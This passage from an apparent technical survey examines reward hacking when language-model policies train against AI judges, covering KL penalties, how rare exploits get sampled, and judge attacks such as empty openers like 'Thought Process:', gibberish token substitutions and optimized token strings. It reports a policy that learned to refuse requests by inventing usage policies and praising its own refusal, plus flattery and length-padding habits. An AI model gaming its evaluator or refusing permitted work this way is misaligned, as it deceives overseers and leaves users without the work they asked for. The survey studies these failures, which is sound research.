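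The result becomes a guarantee about true quality if one treats the judge's error as the change. If the error $e$ satisfies the constraint, average true quality is at least as high as the penalized objective. If not, one can first subtract a constant $C = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\exp(e/\beta)]$ from the error, and the guarantee becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[q] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-C.$$

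In the example, $C$ is 0.14 at $\beta = 1$, so true quality must be at least 1.42, slightly above the reference policy's 1.40. Its actual value is 1.59. At $\beta = 0.5$, $C$ rises to 1.57 and the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.37, so true quality can fall below the reference policy's, and it does, to 0.99.

Defining this set doesn't require deciding which edits preserve a response's quality. Checking whether a real judge's errors fit inside it is harder, because rare, large errors dominate the average of $\exp(e/\beta)$. For a heavy-tailed error, that average is infinite at every $\beta$, so subtracting a constant cannot bring the error into the set. Brekelmans and colleagues derive corresponding sets for other divergences. With a chi-squared penalty, the constraint involves squares instead of exponentials, and an error with finite variance can satisfy it after subtracting a large enough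 constant.

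## How exploits are found

A KL penalty may not rule out an exploit that the reference policy produces with probability one in a billion, because a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of only 20.7 nats from the reference. But training cannot reinforce an exploit until the policy has produced it, and the policy may never produce one this rare.

### Only sampled responses count

Suppose the policy writes $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to a prompt, and let the advantage $A_i$ be the amount by which response $i$ scores above the group's average. A basic policy gradient then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

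$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

A response outside the sample has no term in this sum, so the score the judge would have given it has no effect on the update. Its probability may still change, because all responses share the same parameters and the probabilities must add up to 1.

An attacker who can compute the judge's gradient can estimate how small changes to an input would change its score, and can use that estimate to move toward inputs that nobody has tried yet. A policy gradient uses only the scores of finished responses, so the policy has to come across an exploit by chance.

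Suppose a run draws 8,000 samples per step (16 responses to each of 500 prompts) and lasts 1,000 steps. If an exploit's probability stays constant until the policy first produces it, the waiting times are as follows:

| Probability of the exploit | Average appearances per step | Average wait for the first | Chance of appearing within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | About 1 step | Almost 100% |
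| 1 in a million | 0.008 | 125 steps | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0008 | 1,250 steps | 55% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000008 | 125,000 steps | 0.8% |

The number of samples needed to find an exploit grows in proportion to its rarity, while the KL divergence needed to use it grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A limit on samples therefore protects a judge from very rare exploits much better than a KL penalty does.

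EleutherAI suggests using this argument as a safety check. If a hack is so rare that it would almost certainly never appear in a whole run, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that hacks in that way. Such a small probability is hard to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate it for coding exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that led toward an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to begin that way. At the earliest checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. At 8,000 samples per step, that is the difference between one exploit every 42,000 steps and about two per step.

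The estimate was so low because many different texts lead to the same exploit, and the chosen openings missed the most likely ones. Those openings described a deliberate hack, but early exploits mostly looked accidental. Of 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, 63% followed reasoning that contained no words like "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 17% at a later checkpoint. EleutherAI trained this model on examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, so the shift from seemingly accidental to deliberate exploits might look different in a real reinforcement learning run.

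Training can also make an exploit more likely before the policy has ever produced it in full. Suppose a judge overrates responses that combine two habits, each of which appears independently in one response in a thousand. The combination appears once in a million samples, or every 125 steps. If only the combination earns extra points, training can't reinforce it until it is sampled. But if each habit earns points by itself, training can reinforce both from the start, since each appears eight times per step. Once each habit appears in 10% of responses, the combination appears 80 times per step.

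Ordinary progress on the task can also lead a policy to an exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a prompted judge. The judge gave an extra half point to responses with a particular feature, such as certain words or explicit self-praise. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings. It began last, after step 450, in the two settings where the feature was least associated with good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training for quality makes the feature more common. The policy never hacked in the remaining two of the eight settings. They attribute this to the rarity of the features but did not test that explanation.

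### From the first appearance to a takeover

For Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company's researchers asked a small language model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word. They repeated the experiment with words that differed in how often the model used them before training:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
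|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Prime Intellect's experiment didn't test hacks rare enough to support its conclusion that no hack is too rare to be exploited and that rare ones just take longer. With 128 samples per step, even "Tuesday" should have appeared about once every five steps. A one-in-a-million exploit would have appeared about once every 7,800 steps, but the run lasted only 100.

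The rarer words follow a similar path, with a long quiet period and then a rapid rise. The reason is that policy gradients depend on differences between scores. If an exploit has probability $p$ and scores $\Delta$ points above the other responses, which all score the same, the variance of the scores is

$$p(1-p)\Delta^2.$$

This is tiny while the exploit is rare, largest when half the responses use it, and zero when all of them do. In a related experiment with the word "silver", Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeover, when the word appeared in 34% to 58% of responses.

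Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general limit on how fast training can raise the average reward. Let $V$ be the variance of the judge's scores on the initial policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. Raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the judge's score.

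They also prove an upper limit on training time for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. If a judge scores one response far enough above all the others, training makes that response common within a time proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is its initial probability. Their theorem concerns a good response, but the same calculation applies to an exploit because training uses only the judge's score. Both proofs assume exact gradients, in which every possible response has some influence on every update. Real training uses sampled responses, so a very rare exploit usually has no influence because it isn't sampled.

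A policy can therefore learn slowly even from an accurate judge. Razin and colleagues tested this by shrinking the gaps between a gold judge's scores without changing their order. The modified judge still ranked every pair correctly, but over six passes through the training prompts, true quality rose more slowly with it than with several less accurate judges. Among the judges they compared, score variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training score after one pass and 0.83 with the rise in the gold score. By the same reasoning, a judge that gives nearly all responses the same score would delay both reward hacking and learning. A long delay before hacking begins is therefore good evidence of robustness only if the policy is improving in the meantime.

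Variance also affects which behavior training favors. In the earlier example with three responses, the exploit accounts for only 5% of the variance in the judge's scores under the reference policy, while most comes from the difference between adequate and good answers. If training replaced all the adequate answers with good ones, the exploit would account for all the remaining variance.

Some algorithms strengthen this effect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. Suppose an exploit scores 2.1 and a good answer scores 2. In a group with nine adequate and six good answers, the exploit's advantage is 1.3, compared with 1.1 for each good answer. In a group with fifteen good answers, its advantage is 3.9, and it would still be 3.9 if the exploit scored only 2.001.

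Prime Intellect's results fit this account. The policy adopted the secret word fastest, in 38 steps, when the official task was so hard that the policy's score on it hardly moved. It took 47 steps when it already had a perfect score on the task, and 77 steps when it could still make steady progress. In another test, the researchers added a rule against the letter "v", which the word "silver" breaks. The policy started hacking sooner, apparently because the new rule made the official score harder to raise.

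How often a policy uses an exploit before training is only a rough guide to when the exploit will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, with a flawed automatic checker in place of a judge. Some policies that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach the point where half their samples were hacks. Runs with identical settings also gave different results, because chance decides which responses the policy samples. Hacking came earlier when the policy wrote more responses per prompt and when training began with the easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with the easy problems leaves the hard ones for the end, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

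They then built a simulation that tracks only how likely the policy is to answer each problem correctly, with a hack, or in some other way. At each step, it draws responses and updates these probabilities based on them. For settings outside its training data, the simulation predicted the median point at which hacking starts with an average error of 11%, compared with an error of 24% for estimates from five real runs with the same settings.

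### One policy for all prompts

A norm-bounded attacker can look for a different perturbation for every input, whereas a policy has a single set of parameters for all prompts, which favors exploits that work on every prompt. Suppose the run with 8,000 samples per step uses 10,000 prompts, and each prompt comes up once every 20 steps, with 16 responses each time. If an exploit works on only one prompt, and the policy uses it in one of every thousand responses to that prompt, it appears about once in 1,250 steps. An equally frequent exploit that works on every prompt appears about eight times per step, and each appearance can make the policy more likely to use it on all the other prompts.

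How far hacking spreads from one problem to others depends on the model and the exploit. Deng and colleagues found that reinforcing a hack on one coding problem made hacking more likely on others, and that this effect was much stronger for some problems than for others. The frequency of failures on a problem did not alone determine the strength of its effect. EleutherAI suspects that its models were slow to start hacking because Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking across problems. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen 3 models, but in each of their environments a single loophole worked on every problem. EleutherAI spread 26 kinds of exploit over about 750 problems, so a policy could gain less from repeating one exploit.

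If an exploit works on almost every input, the policy can collapse into producing little else. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such a collapse in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions, with four samples per question. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, decided whether each response matched a reference answer to the question. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's responses were only the words "Thought Process:", and nearly all the others were similar openers with no content. The judge accepted about 90% of them.

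The run contained only 120,000 samples, so the exploit cannot have stayed extremely rare for long. Many ordinary solutions begin with an opener like this one, so the policy may only have had to learn to stop after it.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten openers and punctuation marks on other judges, using five sets of questions. On average, GPT-o1 accepted 6% of these empty responses, Claude 4 12%, GPT-4o 15% and LLaMA3-70B 81%. Larger judges were not safer, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% and the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 13%. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote reduced these errors on some sets of questions and increased them on others.

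The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Such a judge would accept almost any response to a question it could solve. When the researchers removed the question from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B accepted none of the empty responses to grade-school math problems, down from 88%, which supports this idea. On a set of general reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

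As a remedy, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong. It accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. A judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% at worst, so most of the improvement came from those examples. The two judges agreed with human graders about equally well. These tests used fixed strings, so they don't show what a new policy trained against the improved judge would find.

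### Three attacks on process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues tested their three attacks (rewording, optimized token strings and reinforcement learning) on two Skywork judges, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The Skywork judges estimate the chance of success after each step, and a solution's score is the last estimate. The Qwen judge scores each step to locate the first error, and a solution's score is its lowest step score.

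In the rewording test, GPT-4o edited existing solutions, and the researchers scored them with Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B. Edits that preserved the mathematics, such as rephrasing or padding, lowered the average score by at most 0.04. Edits that broke the reasoning had uneven effects. When the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, Qwen's score fell by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. When the solution contained an invented assumption, Qwen's score fell by 0.78 and Skywork's by 0.15.

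Deleting the question lowered scores by only 0.07 points with Qwen and 0.20 with Skywork. Both judges can therefore rate a solution highly without seeing the problem, which should make it easier to find text that scores well on every problem. It is less clear how they handle a solution paired with an unrelated question. According to the paper's text, Skywork detects the mismatch and Qwen mostly misses it, but the reported averages drop more for Qwen.

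For the second attack, the researchers used the judge's gradients to find up to 100 tokens that would raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to competition problems. They then added the tokens to eight solutions from another year's competition. Skywork-1.5B's average score on these solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92, so the tokens also worked on problems that weren't used in the search. Skywork-7B's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

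Tiwari and colleagues think Qwen resisted inserted tokens because the lowest step score determines the total. Added tokens leave the flawed step in place, so they can raise the total only by changing how the judge reads that step. A policy can leave the flawed step out. When they trained a policy against Qwen, it reached the maximum score within 100 training steps and stopped solving any problems. Its entire answer was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Scoring by the lowest step made this exploit easy, because an answer with no mathematics contains no mathematical error.

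Training against Skywork-1.5B led to a different result. The score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, but the policy kept writing elaborate solutions. To find out what the judge was rewarding, the researchers had the policy solve new problems and then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions to the new problems | Average score from Skywork-1.5B |
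|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 43% of the policy's gain (0.169 of 0.395 points). The rest of the gain did not necessarily come from better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

This is consistent with the first test, where rewording hardly mattered, because the solutions in that test came from models that had not trained against the judge, so their wording had not been selected to suit it. If a judge overrates a few unusual phrasings, rewording a typical solution will seldom add or remove one. A policy trained on the judge's scores uses those phrasings often, and rewording removes them. Testing a judge with small perturbations of ordinary text can therefore make it look insensitive to style even when a policy could exploit the phrasings it overrates.

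The difference in model size is another possible explanation. The first test used Skywork-7B, while the policy trained against Skywork-1.5B, which may be more sensitive to wording. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions and scoring them with the smaller judge would help separate the two explanations.

The other tests also have limits. The search for token strings used only eight solutions, with eight more to check the results. For Qwen, the search ended with a lower score than it started with, so a better search might have succeeded. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the competition problems, so training could do little except favor some wrong solutions over others. Prime Intellect's policy hacked fastest under similar conditions. A policy that could solve many of the problems might have improved for some time before it began to exploit either judge.

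### Searching beyond readable text

Language models mostly produce fluent text, which makes up a tiny part of all possible token sequences. The best nonsense string that Kwa and colleagues found is so unlikely under Llama 2 that sampling alone would take around $10^{582}$ attempts to produce it once.

The gibberish attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues avoids this obstacle because it uses a fixed substitution of tokens, so sequences that no language model would normally write become ordinary samples. Before training, these samples averaged −18 points, lower than random tokens. But about 1% of them succeeded, and with 512 samples per training step, that gave about six successes per step, enough for training to reinforce.

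Zhang and colleagues also tried a substitution in which the judge reads the attacking model's token numbers using a different vocabulary. After training, 97.6% of the responses outscored GPT-5's. Against a second judge, built on a Qwen model, the two kinds of substitution succeeded 93% and 98% of the time. The nonsense looked different in each case, which suggests that these judges have many separate exploits outside readable text, and that the starting distribution determines which ones an attacker finds. Bukharin and colleagues found that readable attacks also work, by training a policy to make two judges disagree.

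When the researchers cut the responses from the second kind of substitution to 1,792 tokens or fewer, their average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers. At the full 2,048 tokens, their average jumped from about 7 to above 30, so the high scores did not come from one short trigger phrase. An attacker that builds a string piece by piece, keeping only the pieces that raise the score, could easily miss this pattern. Reinforcement learning can find it because the judge scores only complete responses.

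An ordinary policy starts by writing readable answers, which this judge scores far above most gibberish. If the judge also gives partly garbled answers low scores, a policy that drifts toward gibberish will lose points long before it reaches the patterns the judge overrates, and each update will push it back toward readable text.

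## Whether staying capable limits the attack

An attacker needs nothing more from an altered photograph once it has fooled a classifier, but developers hope to use the policy they train, so an exploit that ruins it defeats the purpose of training. The need to keep the policy capable could limit the attack in several ways. A KL penalty can hold the policy near a reference policy that already works. Other rewards and tasks in the same run can penalize a loss of ability. Developers can also stop a run when the responses visibly get worse.

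### Measuring the turning point

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can move before its quality falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" judge as the standard of true quality. The gold judge labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimized against each small judge and tracked the gold judge's score.

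With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the reference policy, two simple curves fit the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ the later loss, and $b$ shrank smoothly as the small judge grew. In both methods, the gain rises to a peak and then falls, returning to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-$n$ and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

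Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence for the same improvement, because without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because a change unrelated to the reward can add many nats, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot.

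One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 draws, a judge with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100 draws, it picked a description of a tornado. The judge's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The tornado description was still fluent English, so staying close to ordinary text did not keep the answer correct.

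In these experiments, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given drift. The penalty only stopped the drift sooner, as ending the run early would have. It also widened the gap between the small judge's score and the gold score. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows the drift even without a KL penalty.

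A more capable policy was not a stronger attacker. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence and with nearly the same gap between the two judges' scores. But Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and thought the curves might not hold for models that can.

### What later experiments changed

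The same kind of curve appears when training uses no separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs, and measures quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their model, true quality varies normally across responses with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. A policy that has drifted $K$ nats and learned from $M$ comparisons can then gain at most

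$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Drift beyond the logarithm cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 nats if $p=1$ and 6.4 nats if $p=0.001$. Doubling the useful drift requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and smaller judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fit the smallest judge's results almost as well. They only selected or reweighted existing responses, up to 8,192 per prompt. Reinforcement learning uses up KL divergence much faster than best-of-$n$, so developers can't simply adopt these budgets for a training run.

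Ackermann and colleagues found a larger benefit from the KL penalty in 2026. They trained policies on grade-school math problems, with the reward based either on a rule-based match with the known answer or on the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the answer. They also tried a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient, which favors policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

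| Reward | Policy size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Prompted judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Prompted judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the fixed rule, the KL penalty did not help and made the smaller policy worse, but with the judge it kept the larger policy from collapsing. The gradient penalty worked better in every row without keeping the policy near the reference, so drift by itself did not ruin the unpenalized policy.

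In a separate test on chatbot prompts, the researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate. Even with early stopping, the KL penalty raised the 3-billion-parameter policy's final win rate from 44.2% to 52.8%. In this setting, the penalty improved the result beyond what early stopping achieved, unlike in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

### Why many developers dropped the penalty

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them largely on tasks whose results a rule or test can check. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe used in several later projects, has no KL penalty in its objective. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other projects that left the penalty out. It also lists two that kept it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, and both reported large improvements. In one project's test, the KL penalty pulled the policy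 so close to the reference model that the policy's score on competition problems stopped rising.

Developers give different reasons for removing the KL penalty. *MiMo* (2025) reports better performance with no loss of stability. *Magistral* (2025) describes a policy that "diverges substantially regardless", which made it hard to justify the compute needed to keep a copy of the reference model. For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of the two available processors. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing the penalty common practice and reports that this did not lead to overoptimization. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also describes five training runs, none with a KL term.

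This experience is weak evidence about training against a judge, because a rule that compares final answers leaves much less to exploit. Even for reasoning tasks, the evidence is mixed. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty raised average accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%. *APO* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, reports that they learn faster early on without the penalty, but that training is steadier and general abilities are better with it. According to *CARE-RFT* (2026), the penalty preserves factual accuracy and well-calibrated confidence, but it limits gains in reasoning because it can grow without bound on tokens that the reference policy almost never uses.

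Where developers do keep the penalty, it can be too small to exclude much. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a KL penalty always leaves the best policy short of perfect accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. If the reference policy answers correctly with probability $s$, the best penalized policy does so with probability $z$, where

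$$\frac{z}{1-z} = \frac{s}{1-s}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

For $s=40\%$ and $\beta=0.5$, this gives 83%. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used $\beta=0.005$, which multiplies the odds by $e^{200}$ and makes the shortfall negligible. At that setting, a policy that always used a one-in-a-billion exploit would lose only about 0.1 points to the penalty. The penalty still moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned from its own confidence, probably by slowing the change rather than by outweighing the reward gained from collapse.

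The penalty that training applies may also differ from the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that a popular way of estimating KL divergence from samples gives biased gradients.

Some developers penalize drift from a recent copy of the policy instead of the original. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this while rewarding shorter reasoning, so that the policy doesn't suddenly learn to stop before it has solved the problem. Like the running average that Asghari and colleagues use, this limits only how fast the policy drifts. Ackermann and colleagues calculate that after $i$ rounds with a refreshed reference, the best policy is the same as with one fixed reference and a penalty of $\beta/i$. In their experiments, refreshing the reference worked better than keeping it fixed and weakening the penalty, so the result also depends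 on how the policy changes during training.

### How far policies drift without a penalty

A policy may stay fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no KL term and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. As the model improved on each new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Training it to imitate supplied answers produced similar gains, but the model lost much more of its earlier ability.

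The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the researchers built a set of training labels that required the least possible divergence. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the divergence matters more than the training method.

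Shenfeld and colleagues explain the small drift with a theorem. Under simplifying assumptions about the available policies, and with rewards of only 0 or 1, a policy gradient leads to the policy closest to the starting policy in KL divergence among those that always earn the reward. If every distribution over responses is available, that policy gives zero probability to responses that earn no reward and keeps the rest in their original proportions. When the starting policy earns the reward 40% of the time, the drift is $\log(1/0.4)$, or about 0.9 nats.

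The theorem also applies to a judge that accepts some wrong answers. Suppose the starting policy gives a correct answer 40% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time, and the judge accepts both. After training, the exploit makes up only 0.25% of responses. On a harder task where correct answers also start at 0.1%, it would make up half. A capable policy is therefore partly protected, because its correct answers outnumber exploits from the start. The protection disappears if the judge gives graded scores and rates the exploit above a correct answer, because training then keeps favoring the exploit.

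*Magistral*'s report of substantial divergence doesn't necessarily contradict these findings. Under the theorem, the selected policy is the closest successful one, but even that may be far away if success is rare at the start. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models and say the pattern there is unknown.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) examines whether training shrinks the range of problems a model can solve, expands it, or does both in two stages. If training mostly promotes responses the reference policy already gives, developers can find many exploits in advance by sampling that policy heavily, but they will miss some if training also creates responses the reference would practically never give.

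### Other rewards and tasks in the run

Developers can also reward the policy for staying capable by adding $\lambda$ points whenever a response passes an independent check, such as a comparison with a known answer. Suppose the judge scores an exploit $g$ points above a good answer. If the exploit fails the check, the good answer earns more in total when $\lambda > g$. If the exploit leaves the answer correct, both responses earn $\lambda$, so the exploit keeps its $g$-point advantage however large $\lambda$ is.

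The check also covers only some prompts. A training run may combine mathematics problems with known answers and requests for stories that only a judge can score. Because the two tasks share parameters, good habits learned on the problems may carry over to the stories, but the policy can also learn to solve the problems and exploit the judge on the stories.

An added reward can also draw a policy away from answering correctly. Ackermann and colleagues gave a 0.5-billion-parameter policy separate rewards for correct answers and for the required format. Without any penalty, it concentrated too much on the format, which is easier to learn, and this hurt its accuracy. Even a reward for correctness alone had a similar effect on a larger policy. After step 250 of training, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest problems but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest.

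*Aryabhata 2* multiplies the accuracy and format rewards instead of adding them, so good formatting earns no reward when the answer is wrong. This works only where developers can check accuracy, and when the answer is right, the policy can still gain reward from anything the format reward overvalues.

### Exploits that replace the answer

Some exploits replace the work the user asked for, such as the collapse onto empty openers like "Thought Process:". In another example, from the prompted-judge runs in the table above, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained without a penalty began to put excessive brackets and new HTML tags in its responses, and its accuracy dropped after an early peak. A short test with known answers or a look at a few responses reveals such a failure at once.

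Replacement can incur a large KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if a policy collapses its reasoning by departing from the reference policy at a fixed share of positions, the penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. But the proof does not cover a policy that writes an ordinary opener and then stops, because such a policy departs from the reference mainly at one point.

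Developers will also miss a replaced answer if they rely on other judges to notice it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-judge design with a much stronger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained against small judges that scored without reasoning first showed the usual eventual fall in gold score, but those trained against small judges that reasoned first reached very high gold scores.

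The researchers read the responses and found that these policies had learned to refuse. A typical response claimed that the request broke the rules, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and declared the refusal appropriate. The gold judge rated such responses highly, even though its prompt included a rule against responses designed to win high scores. With this strategy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, and ranked above o4-mini. A KL penalty had not improved the training results, so the researchers left it out by default.

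This policy was useless for creative writing, yet every automatic measure favored continuing. A person who asked it for one story would have seen the problem. The policy also fooled the gold judge, which supports the concern about experiments like those of Wolf and colleagues.

### Exploits that accompany a good answer

Other exploits leave the answer intact and add something the judge overrates, such as extra length, elaborate formatting or a compliment to the user. The policy still solves the problem, so it passes capability tests and does not look broken to a developer who samples its responses.

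The KL penalty does apply to these habits, but it is small because the reference policy already has them. Suppose the reference policy ends one response in ten with a compliment. Ending every response with one adds $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, of KL divergence if nothing else changes. At $\beta=0.005$, the penalty is about 0.012 points, so the change is worthwhile if the judge's bonus for compliments raises the average score by more than that. Without a KL term, any bonus is enough to make the change worthwhile.

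Policies learned habits of this kind in most of the tests with planted biases such as self-praise. In Prime Intellect's tests, a policy adopted the secretly rewarded word even when it had a perfect score on the official task. The refusals that Liu and colleagues found ended in self-praise, which a policy could also add to a good answer.

Length is the most familiar case. Gao and colleagues mention optimized policies that wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better. They explain that if longer answers are consistently better in the training data, the judge may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding text after the extra length has stopped helping.

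A model's responses can become much longer with little change in its accuracy on tests. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, a model trained for accuracy averaged 54.0% on mathematics problems with responses of 779 tokens. A version with an additional reward averaged 53.3% with 560 tokens. The first model's responses were 39% longer, but its accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points higher. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varied the strength of a length penalty on 1.5-billion-parameter models. As the penalty weakened, accuracy first rose and then leveled off, while the responses kept getting longer. Neither experiment used a judge that favors length.

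Developers therefore tend to penalize length directly. In one run described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, a response that scored no better than its group's average lost up to 0.25 points if it went beyond 32,768 tokens. Late in the run, the developers added a small reward term for relative length. Developers can correct a habit this way only after someone has noticed it and found a way to measure it, which is easier for length than for flattery.

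Correcting one habit may also leave the others in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a correction for length changed the balance between drift and win rate, but overoptimization persisted and may have become worse.

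## Whether hardening against perturbations helps in reinforcement learning

If a policy in training is an adversary, hardened judges should stay reliable for longer in reinforcement learning. A direct test would harden one judge against norm-bounded perturbations, leave an identical judge unhardened, and train a policy against each until the true quality of its output falls. The closest experiments each omit part of this test. They harden judges against attacks ranging from typos to the output of policies trained to deceive, and they differ in how strongly they then optimize a policy against the judge.

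### Shifted vectors and edited text

Tamber and colleagues hardened copies of a 3-billion-parameter judge in several ways. For the norm-bounded version, they trained the judge on the original token vectors and on the same vectors shifted in a direction that raised its loss.

Other copies trained on altered text. The alterations were random edits to characters and words, token swaps chosen with the judge's gradients, or unrelated sentences inserted into a response. Nobody labeled the altered responses. Instead, the training loss included a penalty whenever an altered response $\tilde y$ outscored the original $y$:

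$$w\,\max\{0,\; r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\}^2,$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the hardening. This partly avoids the problem that nobody can list the edits that preserve quality. The penalty assumes only that a random edit won't improve a response, and the judge may mark the altered version down as far as it likes.

The researchers then attacked each judge on 100 prompts, using rejected responses that all the judges had ranked correctly. The attacker could try 256 edited versions per step for up to 512 steps, and succeeded if a rejected response outscored the chosen one. For inserted sentences, success meant any rise in the chosen response's score. The numbers in brackets are the average number of steps, counting a failed attack as 512.

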